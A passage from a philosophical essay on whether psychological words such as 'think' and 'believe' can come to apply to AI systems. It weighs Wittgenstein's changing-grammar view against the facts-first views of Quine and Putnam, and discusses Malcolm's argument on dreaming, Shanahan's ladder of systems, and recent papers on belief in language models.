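Wittgenstein considered this slower kind of change in his final notebooks, published as *On Certainty* (*Über Gewißheit*, 1970). In §65 he says that when language-games change, concepts change, and the meanings of words change with the concepts. The practice comes first in this account, so a philosopher who redefines "think" in an article, without changing any language-game, has not yet changed the concept or the meaning of the word.

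In §§95–99, Wittgenstein compares the claims that people check to the water in a river, and what they hold fixed while checking to the river-bed. In the earlier example, the user's claim that the March file is missing belongs to the water, because a colleague can check it. While she checks, she takes for granted that files don't come and go by themselves and that "March" still means what it meant that morning. These assumptions belong to the river-bed.

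Wittgenstein compares the claims that people take for granted to a river bed, which can shift. A claim that people once tested can harden, so that they stop testing it and use it to test other things, and a hardened claim can become fluid again. He distinguishes the movement of the water from the shift of the bed, but says there is no sharp division between the two. The bank is partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, which the river washes away in one place and deposits in another. *River bed of Thoughts* (2023) observes that this image suggests a way in which conceptual change may come about.

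One of Wittgenstein's own examples of a fixed point stopped being true eighteen years after he died, when two men walked on the moon. He had written that, within our system of thought, it was certain that nobody had ever been there, because the whole of physics ruled it out.

That example also shows that the river-bed contains more than rules for words, since "Someone has been on the moon" made sense even when people ruled it out. In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024) use "grammar" in Wittgenstein's broad sense, which covers both conventions, such as "A rod has a length", and natural certainties, such as "Human babies cannot feed themselves".

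"Machines cannot think" could be a rule, like the sentence about rods, or a certainty that can prove false, as the certainty that nobody had been on the moon did when astronauts went there. On the changing-grammar view, it is a rule. But if a sentence's role can change, this one may have had a different role in 1950 than it has now.

Wittgenstein's image suits rules that change slowly and unevenly. If someone refused to count a burned child's screams as a sign of pain, we would have almost no way to teach them the word "pain", so that rule is about as fixed as any. The rule that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think looks less fixed. Speakers already relax it for dolls and spirits, and could relax it further while still saying everything they now say about each other.

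The riverbed image doesn't fit changes made at will. Wittgenstein asks in the *Investigations* whether he can say "bububu" and mean that he will go for a walk if it doesn't rain. He can't, because nobody has given those sounds a place in a language. The metre was a special case, since an official body had the authority to redefine it and laboratories were ready to follow. No official body has that authority over "think". A company that advertises a thinking computer adds slightly to how the word is used, but the word's grammar changes only if a great many people come to talk and act accordingly.

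*Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty* finds these remarks hard to reconcile with others in the same notebooks, where Wittgenstein treats certain convictions as the foundation of all inquiry. Foundations that can shift may seem a poor answer to a sceptic who doubts that we know anything. The difficulty is much smaller for the meaning of "think". Speakers need its rules to stay the same long enough to understand each other, and a rule that takes two generations to change is stable enough for that.

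### Rules that no fact makes true

Philosophers call the independence of grammar from facts the "autonomy of grammar". Wittgenstein explains it in *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979), a record of classes he gave in 1932–33. He calls rules arbitrary in the sense that they are "not responsible to some sort of reality", and contrasts them with laws of nature. A rule for using a word describes nothing, so it can't misdescribe something as a mistaken law of nature does.

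Wittgenstein's example is negation. In standard English two negatives cancel out, so "I didn't see nobody" means I saw somebody, but in many dialects the second negative reinforces the first. A schoolteacher may feel that the negatives must cancel because of what negation is. Wittgenstein would reply that the other rule only fails to match "negation" as the teacher uses the word. The rules make negation what it is, so neither group has described it better.

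Facts bear on rules differently, by making them useful or pointless. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the practice of pricing a lump of cheese by weighing it. If lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, this practice would lose its point. Shopkeepers would look for another way to sell cheese, but they would not have found out that the rule was false or that cheese had really cost something else all along.

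*On Certainty* contains more dramatic cases. In §617 Wittgenstein says that certain events would make it impossible for him to go on with the old language-game. Elsewhere he imagines such events, including houses gradually turning into steam and cattle that stand on their heads, laugh and speak comprehensible words. In §§645–646 he considers a milder case, in which a man who says that he can't be making a mistake may one day come to think that he wasn't competent to judge. If this happened always or often, Wittgenstein says, it would completely alter the character of the language-game. People could go on saying "I can't be mistaken", but their listeners would learn to take this as only an expression of confidence.

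Wittgensteinians disagree about how grammar is related to facts. In §617 Wittgenstein asks whether it isn't obvious that certain facts are conditions for the possibility of a language-game, and in the next remark he backs away from one way of understanding that. Mota, in *Rhees' Reading of Wittgenstein's On Certainty*, accepts that grammar and facts are related but denies that facts are conditions of grammar. He thinks it is an illusion that general facts of nature make language as a whole possible, because grammar determines what counts as a general fact of nature. His criticism does little to weaken the changing-grammar view, which doesn't depend on a theory of language as a whole, only on particular cases like that of the cheese, in which people can say in ordinary words what has happened and why they no longer bother with a rule.

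The autonomy of grammar also explains why a change in the rules for "think" would not be a discovery that machines think. Suppose that by 2050 everyone applies the word to machines in earnest. On the changing-grammar view, this would not show that Hacker was mistaken, because he was reporting the rules of his day and may have reported them correctly. Discoveries about what machines can do and how it feels to work with them may have led people to drop the old restriction without refuting it.

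Dropping the restriction would not show that any machine thinks, either. "The toddler is thinking about lunch" has a clear use in English, and it is often false. "The agent is thinking about the March figures" has no such use under the current rules. If new rules gave it one, the sentence could be true or false, and people would still have to find out which.

### Nyiri's argument

Nyiri applies all this to machines. His argument has five steps.

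1. By the present rules, psychological predicates apply to human beings, to some extent to animals, to ghosts for people who believe in them, and to dolls in pretence. They apply to machines only figuratively.
2. If people's surroundings change enough, a language-game can become awkward or lose its point.
3. Suppose that computers come to accomplish, in important areas, feats that would require intelligence in people.
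4. Suppose also that people's attitudes and behaviour towards computers change accordingly.
5. One would then expect the words to shift in meaning, so that people tended to ascribe to computers "a kind of thinking, a sort of consciousness", and perhaps even emotions and pain.

This is a prediction about speakers, and it depends on two suppositions. Nyiri does not say here that computers think, or that people would be right to say so, except in the sense that they would be following the rules they had by then.

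The third step is not enough without the fourth. Multiplying large numbers takes intelligence in people, but pocket calculators did it for decades and few of their owners came to believe that calculators think. So the argument depends largely on the change in attitudes, and Nyiri says only that this change must be relevant and appropriate. If the new attitudes include regarding computers as thinkers, the argument is circular, because the fifth step merely repeats the fourth. One can avoid this by describing the attitudes without using the disputed words. For example, people might leave a machine to work unsupervised, ask it for its reasons and act on them, or stop trusting it with certain work after it had failed.

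Nyiri also uses *On Certainty* a little more freely than the text allows. To support the second step, he says it is "indeed the case" that rule and empirical proposition merge into one another, where Wittgenstein only asks whether they do. He also relies on §617, where the events are sudden and shocking. Talking cattle would halt an old language-game at once, while office software improves a little every year, so its users have time to adjust their words without noticing. The cheese example is a closer parallel, because shopkeepers could put up with some shrinkage for years before weighing seemed pointless.

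Nyiri credits the argument to Otto Neumaier, whose paper "A Wittgensteinian View of Artificial Intelligence" appeared in a 1987 collection. But in the passages Nyiri quotes, Neumaier sets a more demanding condition. He says that psychological words are inseparable from human life, and that as children we learn to see some events as behaviour, and some behaviour as a sign of thinking or being in pain. He thinks Wittgenstein leaves open the possibility that developing artificial intelligence will become a meaningful enterprise, but does not himself clear the way for it. According to Neumaier, the field could achieve its aims only after "a radical change in our form of life".

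The difference affects what would count as evidence that the change had begun. Nyiri might accept an office where everyone says that the computer thinks the file is missing, provided that the staff also behaved accordingly. Neumaier would presumably want to know how the staff's children learned the word "think". Their form of life would be much as it was if they learned the word from people alone and later extended it to computers for convenience, but it might change if they learned it partly from machines that answered them and asked them questions. Nyiri's position is closer to Neumaier's than his argument suggests, because he goes on to say that computers are already altering our psychological language-game, even if they never become more than fast information-processors in boxes.

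Nyiri doesn't expect all the words to shift together. He suggests that fully understanding chess involves understanding its part in people's lives, including the emotions that surround it, and it is hard to see how anything could know about those emotions without having felt some. He recalls that Turing thought the surest way to build a thinking machine would be to give it cameras, microphones and wheels and let it roam the countryside, and that Turing proposed to educate a "child machine" partly by punishment and reward. Once people speak of a machine's pain, they have to ask what they owe it. Nyiri therefore concludes that the question of applying psychological predicates to machines is, "in the last analysis, an ethical one". If he is right, speakers have a reason to care how usage changes, so waiting to see what happens is not enough.

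### Shanker's warning

Shanker, as Nyiri quotes him, held that the concept of consciousness "simply cannot be applied to a machine", so computers do not lack consciousness in the way a sleeping person does. Yet he could imagine people changing the concept of thought so that it made sense to describe mechanical operations as thinking, and he feared the result. If people can extend the word to machines, he saw little reason why they should not reason in the opposite direction and deny autonomy and consciousness to human beings. He expected this to have social and political consequences.

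Shanker's warning is consistent with the claim that grammar can change. He gives people a reason to resist one particular change, so he must accept that it could happen.

In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at children in the street and say that they are mere automata. He thinks the words become meaningless under ordinary circumstances. But in other notes he observes that some people, whom he calls mentally defective, may seem to others to talk more automatically than the rest of us. Nyiri thinks this is because others do not treat these people as full members of the community. If the way people are treated shapes grammar, a community could apparently make psychological predicates stop applying to some of its members by treating them badly enough.

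Anyone who holds the changing-grammar view has to explain how we can criticize a community whose rules for "think" and "suffer" exclude some people. One reply is that describing how words change does not mean endorsing every change. A stronger reply is that we judge other communities in our own language. By our rules the excluded people plainly think and suffer, so we can call what the community says about them false as well as cruel. But on this view we can't say that a fact independent of all language-games makes our rules the right ones, and many people will want to say that about suffering.

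Nyiri's own reply to Shanker draws on *The Second Self* (1984), in which the American sociologist Sherry Turkle described how children who had grown up with computers readily credited them with some sort of consciousness. The youngest might come to see computers as "sort of" alive, at least in places where it was bad manners to crash a running program. Older children said that computers think but do not feel, and contrasted free will with programming. They also separated being conscious from being alive, and Turkle suggested that they might be the first generation to grow up with such a radical split between the two. Nyiri thinks that such observations should lessen the worry. He also cites Turkle's account of hackers, who had built a close community with its own rituals and language around their machines, as a sign that companionship would survive.

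The children are a good counterexample to the idea that people who grant thought to machines must end by denying it to each other. They granted it and went on describing human beings as richly as before, because they now distinguished people from machines by feelings, which the machines seemed to lack. A child who grows up with a machine that speaks warmly and appears to take offence may not draw the line there. Turkle's evidence is also about how children classify things, whereas Shanker was worried about what governments and employers might do with a mechanical picture of people. Children's conversations about electronic toys tell us very little about that.

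### Shanahan and the natural home of "belief"

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an artificial intelligence researcher at Imperial College London, discussed how people describe language models. He predicted, much more cautiously than Nyiri, that the sudden presence of "exotic, mind-like entities" might change how people use "believes" and "thinks", or might lead them to introduce new words instead. He expected this to take time, perhaps a long period of living with such machines, and advised readers to resist anthropomorphism until then.

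Some readers noticed only Shanahan's warnings. He had written that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences, and they took this as a claim about what such systems fundamentally are. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he distrusts all claims about what things really are and prefers to ask how people use words, or should use them. When he says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means roughly that it is "not always appropriate" to apply the word to them when it would be appropriate for a human who said the same thing. He is not ruling out that the word could ever apply to a system built on a language model.

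Shanahan explains what makes the word appropriate by describing a series of systems, each of which adds something to the last. The simplest is the bare model, a mathematical function that takes a sequence of words or word-fragments and returns a probability for each possible next one. Given "Twinkle twinkle", it assigns a high probability to "little star". Shanahan accepts that such a model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But nobody takes it literally when someone says Wikipedia knew that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he thinks talk of belief is misleading for something that does nothing until engineers put it inside a larger system.

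The next step is a simple chatbot, in which engineers surround the model with one loop that draws words from it to make a reply and another that alternates between the replies and what the user types. This system behaves in some way, so the idea that it has beliefs at least makes sense. It is natural to say that a chatbot thinks you wrote a certain paper, and saying so helps other people follow the conversation. Shanahan still wouldn't say it has beliefs in the full sense, because you can't point to a pot, ask the chatbot whether it is full of water, and have it go and look. The word "belief" naturally belongs in what he calls a primal scene like this one, in which a person engages with the world, finds something out, and changes what she does and says.

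Systems that take in images are further up, followed by systems that can act by fetching web pages or running programs, and finally systems with a body, either a robot or a figure in a simulated world. In the later paper, Shanahan says that the need for caution in speaking of belief gradually lessens with each step. He is stricter in the earlier paper, where he discusses a program that labels a picture "dog" but may be responding to the kennel, and SayCan, a robot that used a language model to choose among simple actions such as finding a sponge. He concludes that people should be "just as cautious" about systems with bodies as about systems without them, because SayCan had learned its language from text alone and did very little with it. Having a body is therefore not enough. A system comes closer to the home of "belief" as its words depend on what it finds, and affect what it does, in more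 varied ways.

Shanahan predicts that usage will shift, which could happen without any change in the machines. His ladder instead describes machines coming closer to fitting the word as we already use it. That would require no change in grammar, and some readers think Wittgenstein already allowed for it. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, draws attention to §207 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines a people whose speech sounds articulate but has no regular connection with what they do, and denies that they have a language. Raleigh infers that an inorganic machine could count as thinking, by the rules as Wittgenstein understood them, if its words and deeds were connected richly enough, in the right setting and with the right history.

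Whether something counts as calculating depends as much on its setting as on its performance. Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident, and an animal that produces the answer to 25 × 20 by walking over the machine's keys. He hesitates to call this calculating, because signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning in everyday counting and measuring.

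### AI agents on the ladder

The AI agents of late 2026 belong at least among the systems that can act, and those that operate robots rank higher still. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the basic design of "language agents". The program observes its surroundings and reflects on its observations, then uses a language model to make a plan from its beliefs and desires. Most such agents worked in text environments, but the technology for putting them to work in the physical world already existed. Describing a program in these words doesn't show that it has beliefs or desires, since the designer of a filing system could label one drawer "beliefs" and another "desires". By Shanahan's test, it matters more whether what the agent stores as beliefs changes when it observes something unexpected.

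The agent that searched for the March figures passes that test, at least where files are concerned. The user can open its folder too, and both can be wrong about what is in it. "The agent thinks the file is missing" therefore seems to need fewer caveats than "the chatbot thinks you wrote that paper", but it still needs some. Shanahan points out that the expectations people attach to talk of belief come from a mutual understanding based on a common evolutionary heritage, which machines do not share. So the user should not infer that the agent is worried about the file, or that it will remember the incident next week.

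Fenoglio counts Shanahan as an ally, but on his own account a machine can't move towards making a commitment by degrees. Wheels and cameras would bring it no closer, because "no architectural provision can confer" standing among speakers. Shanahan can accept this and still say that the word "belief" fits the machine better once it has them, because a person can look into a pot and find it empty without anyone holding her to account.

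Nyiri's prediction involves both machines' abilities and people's attitudes, which need not change together. Suppose a robot can go and look at the pot, but everyone continues to treat it as an appliance. The word "believes" would suit the robot by Shanahan's test, though hardly anyone would use it. Now suppose that people confide in a simple chatbot, blame it, take its advice, and seriously say that it believes what it tells them. If enough people do so for long enough, their usage becomes the rule, and by that rule the chatbot has beliefs, even though it can't check anything it says. Someone who thinks those people would still be wrong has to appeal to something besides usage.

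## The view that facts about minds and machines decide, whatever people say

Suppose the people of a remote mining town mistake pyrite for gold. They call it gold, teach their children the word by pointing at it, and hide it under their floorboards. Fifty years later a trader tests it with scales and acid and finds that it isn't gold. The townspeople are dismayed, because they had always meant to save the same metal that people elsewhere save. They were wrong to call it gold, even though they all used the word in the same way.

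On the facts-first view, people who seriously say that a simple chatbot believes what it tells them could be wrong, no matter how many of them say it or for how long, because "believes" refers to a real state and whether the chatbot is in that state depends on the chatbot. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a community might never say that any machine thinks and yet be surrounded by machines that do.

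Hacker and Nyiri disagree about whether the rules for "think" will last, but both assume that rules settle where the word applies. People who hold the facts-first view deny this, so they must explain how a sentence that looks like a rule can turn out to be false. They can draw on the American philosopher W. V. Quine for this. They must also explain how a word can apply to things because of features its users know nothing about, and for that they rely on Hilary Putnam.

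### Quine and the line between meaning and fact

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, like "No bachelor is married". They call it synthetic if its truth also depends on how things are, like "No bachelor in this street owns a car". Hacker's distinction between grammar and fact is slightly different, because he thinks grammatical statements express rules and describe nothing. But he too needs a line between what language settles and what the world settles. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that nobody had managed to draw such a line.

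He began with attempts to define "analytic". We get "No bachelor is married" from a truth of logic, "No unmarried man is married", by replacing "unmarried man" with its synonym "bachelor". So we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms. One proposed test is that swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. But as far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in most sentences, although they differ in meaning. They fail if we include sentences that start with "necessarily", since it isn't necessary that whatever has a heart has kidneys. But "necessarily" then has to mean something like "analytically", the word we were trying to define.

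Quine's other argument is about testing. A colleague who checks a report that the March file is missing, and finds the file in the folder, can conclude that the report was wrong. She could also conclude that she has opened the wrong folder, or that her screen is showing an old list. Quine thought that people always test sentences in groups like this, so they can keep any sentence if they change enough of the others, and they may have reason to give up any sentence. He pointed out that some physicists had proposed revising a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. In a passage that *Do Brains Think?* quotes against Bennett and Hacker, he denies that anyone can separate how much of a given sentence's truth comes from language and how much comes from the facts.

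If Quine is right, "machines cannot think" is a sentence that people seldom test and hold firmly, though only as a matter of degree, and a good enough theory of thinking could give them reason to drop it. This is close to Wittgenstein's picture of the river and its bed, but Wittgenstein still distinguished the two, while Quine thought sentences differed only in how hard they would be to give up.

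Two Oxford philosophers, H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, answered him in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956). They noted that people who learn the words "analytic" and "synthetic" from a few examples then agree about new ones, which would be hard to explain if the words marked no difference. Suppose someone says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We don't believe him, but talking to the child could change our minds. Now suppose he says that the three-year-old is an adult. If he insists that he doesn't mean she is unusually mature, we don't ask for evidence, because we no longer understand him.

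Grice and Strawson also accepted that people may give up any sentence, but denied that this erases the distinction between changing one's mind about the facts and coming to use words differently. If the same words can be true in one sense and false in another, it makes sense to speak of changing a concept. So if people in 2050 agree that machines think, we can still ask which kind of change has happened.

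This is a good defence of the distinction, and I think few philosophers would now give it up altogether. But Hacker also needs "machines cannot think" to fall on the same side of it as "no three-year-old is an adult", and Grice and Strawson's own test doesn't clearly put it there. Wittgenstein's students may well have found "a machine thinks" unintelligible in 1934, but a person who hears today that an AI agent thinks a file is missing might simply ask what makes you say so.

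Putnam accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction but argued that it matters very little. In "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962) he contrasted "bachelor" with "kinetic energy". Being an unmarried man is the only thing that makes someone a bachelor, and no laws of nature are about bachelors as such, so no discovery could compete with the definition. Physicists once treated "kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity" as a definition too. Then Einstein's theory gave a different formula, which is close to the old one at low speeds. Physicists thought they had learned something about kinetic energy. They could revise one law and still be talking about the same quantity because the term also occurred in many other laws. "Think" is connected with perceiving, remembering, speaking, learning and acting, so in this respect it looks more like "kinetic energy" than like "bachelor".

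### Words for things whose nature nobody knows yet

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam argued that what a word applies to can depend on facts nobody knows yet. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long formula that he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even so, Putnam says, "water" on Earth applied to H₂O and "water" on Twin Earth applied to XYZ. A traveller who brought a flask of XYZ home to Earth in 1750 and called it water would have been wrong, though nobody could have shown it for decades.

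On this account, people explain the word "water" with samples, such as what is in this glass and that lake, and intend it to apply to whatever has the same nature as most of the samples. Being clear and drinkable helps people recognize water, but a liquid with those properties isn't water unless it also has that nature. A speaker can use the word without being able to identify water. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms because he relied on other people who could.

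Philosophers call a class whose members share such a nature a natural kind. If "belief" names a natural kind, the engineer who claims to have found a belief in a computer's circuits has a better answer to Bennett and Hacker. She can say that she identified the state people share when they believe things, then found the same state in the computer. Astronomers who report water in a comet proceed the same way, without first needing a special criterion for water in comets.

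The mining town story shows a limit to this view. The townspeople were wrong to call their pyrite gold because they meant the word to apply to the metal that others were trading. If they had never heard of any other metal and cared only about the glitter, their word "gold" might have applied to pyrite. Facts about a hidden nature settle where a word applies only if its speakers use the word to track that nature, and that depends on the speakers.

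### Malcolm on dreams

Dreaming is a useful test case because scientists began to rely on a new kind of evidence for it, and philosophers at the time disputed whether the scientists were still studying the same thing. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers have periods of rapid eye movement (REM). According to *'53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, in Psychiatric News, they questioned ten people during 27 of these periods and heard 20 dreams. When they questioned the same people 23 times while their eyes were still, they heard no dream 19 times. It was soon natural to suggest that eye movements and brain waves could show when a person was dreaming and for how long.

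The American philosopher Norman Malcolm, a student and friend of Wittgenstein's, objected to this in *Dreaming* (1959). He argued against the common view that a dream is a series of experiences that someone has while asleep and may remember afterwards. His argument was roughly as follows.

1. To use the word "dream", people need a criterion for saying that someone has had one.
2. The criterion is that the person tells a dream on waking, or at least wakes with the impression of having dreamt.
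3. Nothing that people do while sound asleep could show that they are judging or noticing anything, because if it did, it would also show that they were not sound asleep.
4. So nobody could ever check the report against an experience during sleep, and the idea of such an experience has no content.
5. Scientists can connect dreams with eye movements only by relying on what people say when they wake up.
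6. If scientists then let eye movements decide whether someone has dreamt, they have adopted a new criterion, and with it a new concept under the old name.

Malcolm compared having thoughts in a dream with climbing a mountain in a dream. Nobody infers from the dream that the sleeper climbed a mountain, and Malcolm thought it equally wrong to infer that the sleeper had the thoughts while asleep.

Sutton, in a chapter also called *Dreaming*, points out that Malcolm did not identify dreams with waking reports, though readers have consistently taken him to deny that dreams are experiences during sleep. Malcolm allowed that a person can be sound asleep for an hour and dream "during that sleep". But he rejected the idea that a dream happens at 3.15 and lasts ten minutes, as a bout of snoring might. He said that nobody has a way of settling such things in ordinary conversation, so it makes no sense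 to ask when in the night someone dreamt.

Step 5 is the argument that Bennett and Hacker later used about pain and the brain, and it is sound as far as it goes. Step 2 is less secure, even as an account of ordinary speech. People say that a dog is dreaming when its paws twitch, although no dog has ever told anyone a dream. Malcolm could partly answer this objection, because he claimed to describe only the "basic sense" of the word. Step 6 matters most for the dispute about machines, because if every change of criterion brings a new concept, no discovery could show that machines think in the sense that people had in mind before the discovery.

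### Putnam's reply

Putnam answered in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962). His main example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, is multiple sclerosis, which is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other diseases and few patients have all of them. Some neurologists suspected that a virus caused it. His reply follows, with the steps filled in.

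1. Suppose neurologists establish that a certain virus causes the typical cases.
2. They may then use the virus to decide doubtful cases, which they used to decide by symptoms.
3. By Malcolm's principle, they have a new criterion and therefore a new concept, and have stopped talking about multiple sclerosis.
4. But they set out to learn what causes multiple sclerosis, and have now learned it.
5. So scientists can change how they identify something without changing what they are talking about.
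6. Researchers who use eye movements as evidence of dreaming may likewise be learning more about dreaming.

Putnam also doubted that Malcolm had found a rule. He said a dictionary-maker would notice that every paediatrician must be a doctor, but would find no such connection between dreams and waking impressions. Malcolm said the connection lay in a deeper grammar. Putnam replied that this kind of logical dependence "does not exist" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming*, 2015).

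Researchers have since identified a cause of the disease in his example, though not quite as he imagined. In 2022 Kjetil Bjornevik and colleagues reported, from the records of more than ten million US military personnel, that the risk of multiple sclerosis rose 32-fold after infection with the Epstein–Barr virus. But nearly everyone catches that virus and very few develop the disease, so doctors can't diagnose it by finding the virus. Learning a cause doesn't always provide a better test. Still, it would be strange to say that Bjornevik was studying a different disease from the one neurologists were diagnosing in 1962.

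The example defeats step 6 of Malcolm's argument as a general principle. It doesn't quite defeat Malcolm on dreams, because he could say that the two cases differ. A patient with multiple sclerosis has something wrong with her nerves, whatever anyone says about it, but Malcolm disputed that anything comparable goes on in sleep for a dream report to describe. The philosophers Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor answered in 1965 that scientists may accept that something exists because it belongs to the simplest and most plausible account that makes good predictions, even if no criterion guarantees that it exists.

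### What sleep research has added

Later experiments showed that REM sleep and dreaming are not the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people report dreams after about 82 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, but also after 43 per cent of awakenings from other sleep. Sutton describes Mark Solms's study of dreaming in 361 neurological patients and controls. Two large groups of patients had stopped dreaming altogether after damage to the front or the back of the brain, although they still had ordinary REM sleep.

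Researchers found out that REM sleep could occur without dreams by asking people whether they had dreamt, so they still relied on dream reports, as Malcolm would have expected. But Malcolm has trouble explaining why anybody was wrong. By his account, a scientist who treated REM sleep as the mark of dreaming had adopted a new concept, so no later experiment could have shown that the scientist was mistaken about dreams. Putnam can agree with sleep researchers that some of them had a false theory of dreaming and others corrected it.

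Experiments on lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming, bear more directly on Malcolm's third step. Before going to sleep, volunteers agree to move their eyes in a pattern, such as right-left-right-left, when they realise they are dreaming. Electrodes pick up the signal during REM sleep, and the volunteers confirm it when they wake. Some have responded to sounds that experimenters played. Dreamers have also signalled at the start and end of a task so that researchers could time it, and certain actions seem to take slightly longer in dreams than in waking life. Researchers therefore now have a use for the question of how long something lasted in a dream, which Malcolm thought senseless.

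Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, considers these signals the strongest evidence against Malcolm. Malcolm would surely have replied that anyone who can send a signal is not sound asleep, since he said the same of people whose dreams include the thunder outside. Rosen answers that scientists now define the stages of sleep by brain activity. Malcolm would have called that another new concept, so the experiments alone can't refute him. But his reply is now harder to defend, because the volunteers lie slack with their eyes closed, and anyone at the bedside would say they were fast asleep. If Malcolm denied that, he would be the one departing from ordinary usage.

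The signals come from an unusual kind of dream and can't confirm what happens in others. Rosen herself thinks people often invent parts of their dream reports, because they forget dreams quickly and tidy up what was bizarre. Her doubt differs from Malcolm's because she can call a report inaccurate only by granting that there was an experience to get wrong.

An argument from dreams to machines has an obvious weakness. Sleep researchers started with people who everyone agreed had dreams, and looked for what went on in them. There are no machines that everyone agrees can think, so a researcher studying machine thought has to start with human beings and apply the word "think" to something else, as biologists have long done.

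### Deciding flies

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how scientists first looked for cognition in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds, which have no nervous systems. The paper takes this practice to suggest that very different structures can produce cognition if their parts are suitably arranged. It treats computers as the next candidates and leaves cognitive science to find out which arrangements produce cognition.

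The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that biologists who write that a fly "decides" usually mean this literally, not figuratively or in a technical sense. On her view, which she calls literalism, the word has the same meaning for flies as for people, and scientists are discovering that it applies more widely than people thought. She thinks that scientific models are replacing the human case as the standard for what counts as deciding.

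One of Figdor's examples is a model of quick choices that psychologists developed for humans. In the model, a person judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right gathers unreliable evidence for each answer until one total reaches a threshold. The model predicts how often people will err and how much longer they will take when the choice is hard. Researchers found that fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour also take longer when the strengths are close, and that the same equations fit their behaviour. Figdor considers this a better reason to say that flies decide than a casual impression that they look hesitant.

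Bennett and Hacker complained that Dennett never specified the likeness that was supposed to justify stretching a word. Figdor's approach answers this complaint, because the equations specify the likeness exactly. But the same equation can describe very different things. A swinging pendulum and a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form, and nobody concludes that the circuit swings. A literalist has to add that the model captures what deciding is, while the pendulum equation leaves out movement through space, which is essential to swinging. That may be so, but the equations can't establish it, and Hacker would say that the model also leaves out essential features of deciding, such as having reasons.

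Figdor's argument concerns living things, but a model of this kind includes no reference to living tissue. Anyone who accepts her argument for flies needs another reason to reject a similar argument for a machine whose choices fit the same model.

### What ordinary talk is evidence for

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply the facts-first approach to language models, but they also count ordinary speech as evidence. Many users talk to chatbots as if the chatbots had beliefs and desires. Grzankowski and colleagues take this as defeasible evidence about what the concepts of belief and desire cover, meaning that further findings can outweigh it. They think nobody should trust, for example, the talk of people who were taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

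They compare "belief" with "plant". Ordinary speech isn't final, in their view, since botanists have told us that kelp isn't a plant. But green plants fall into larger and smaller natural groups, and we have to look at what people call plants to find out which group the word refers to. A narrow group of green algae would leave out too much. In the same way, if people readily speak of what a model believes, theorists of belief should look for a kind that includes those cases, and any theorist who excludes them should explain why so many people are wrong.

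Most of the paper examines attempts to give that explanation, one of which is to point to failures. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other people's probably hasn't learned arithmetic, and sceptics say that language models are like her. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake was more like bad eyesight than an inability to count. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

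Other sceptics argue that a system that only learned to predict the next word can't be reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a task in logic. An explanation in terms of arithmetic also doesn't rule out one in terms of beliefs, just as explaining a human being in terms of neurons doesn't. They make an exception for consciousness. A model that has learned from countless human descriptions of experience would produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experience, so its training does undercut them as evidence that it is conscious.

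They end up defending a modest view. On an account of belief derived from Fodor, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and helps cause one's behavior in the way a belief does. They call such a state an "F-belief". The agent that looked for the March figures would F-believe that the file was missing if some state inside it represented this, led the agent to check the backup, and changed when the file turned up. Engineers could look for such a state and alter it to see whether the agent stopped searching.

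Grzankowski and colleagues admit that Fodor's account may be false or incomplete as a description of human belief. Hacker could therefore grant that agents have F-beliefs but compare the term with Chomsky's "cognize", a new word that takes its credibility from an old one. They reply that F-belief isn't an arbitrary invention, because it is a real and genuinely mental kind of state, though a minimal one. I think this reply succeeds only if F-beliefs also turn out to largely account for human belief. Agents and people would then share a state that can properly be called belief. If human belief works quite differently, "F-belief" uses the word "belief" in a new sense.

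### Starting from what anyone can see

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge. They set consciousness aside as too hard. They start from what they regard as plain observations, rather than from a theory of belief or research into what happens inside the model. One is that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when you ask it for the capital of France. Another is that it corrects itself when you tell it that it has credited a book to the wrong author.

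Cappelen and Dever infer the rest in steps. Whatever reliably answers questions on a subject knows something about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Many philosophers would call these connections conceptual truths. Cappelen and Dever claim only that they are reasonable inferences, which very strong evidence might overturn, so their argument doesn't require taking sides between Quine and his critics.

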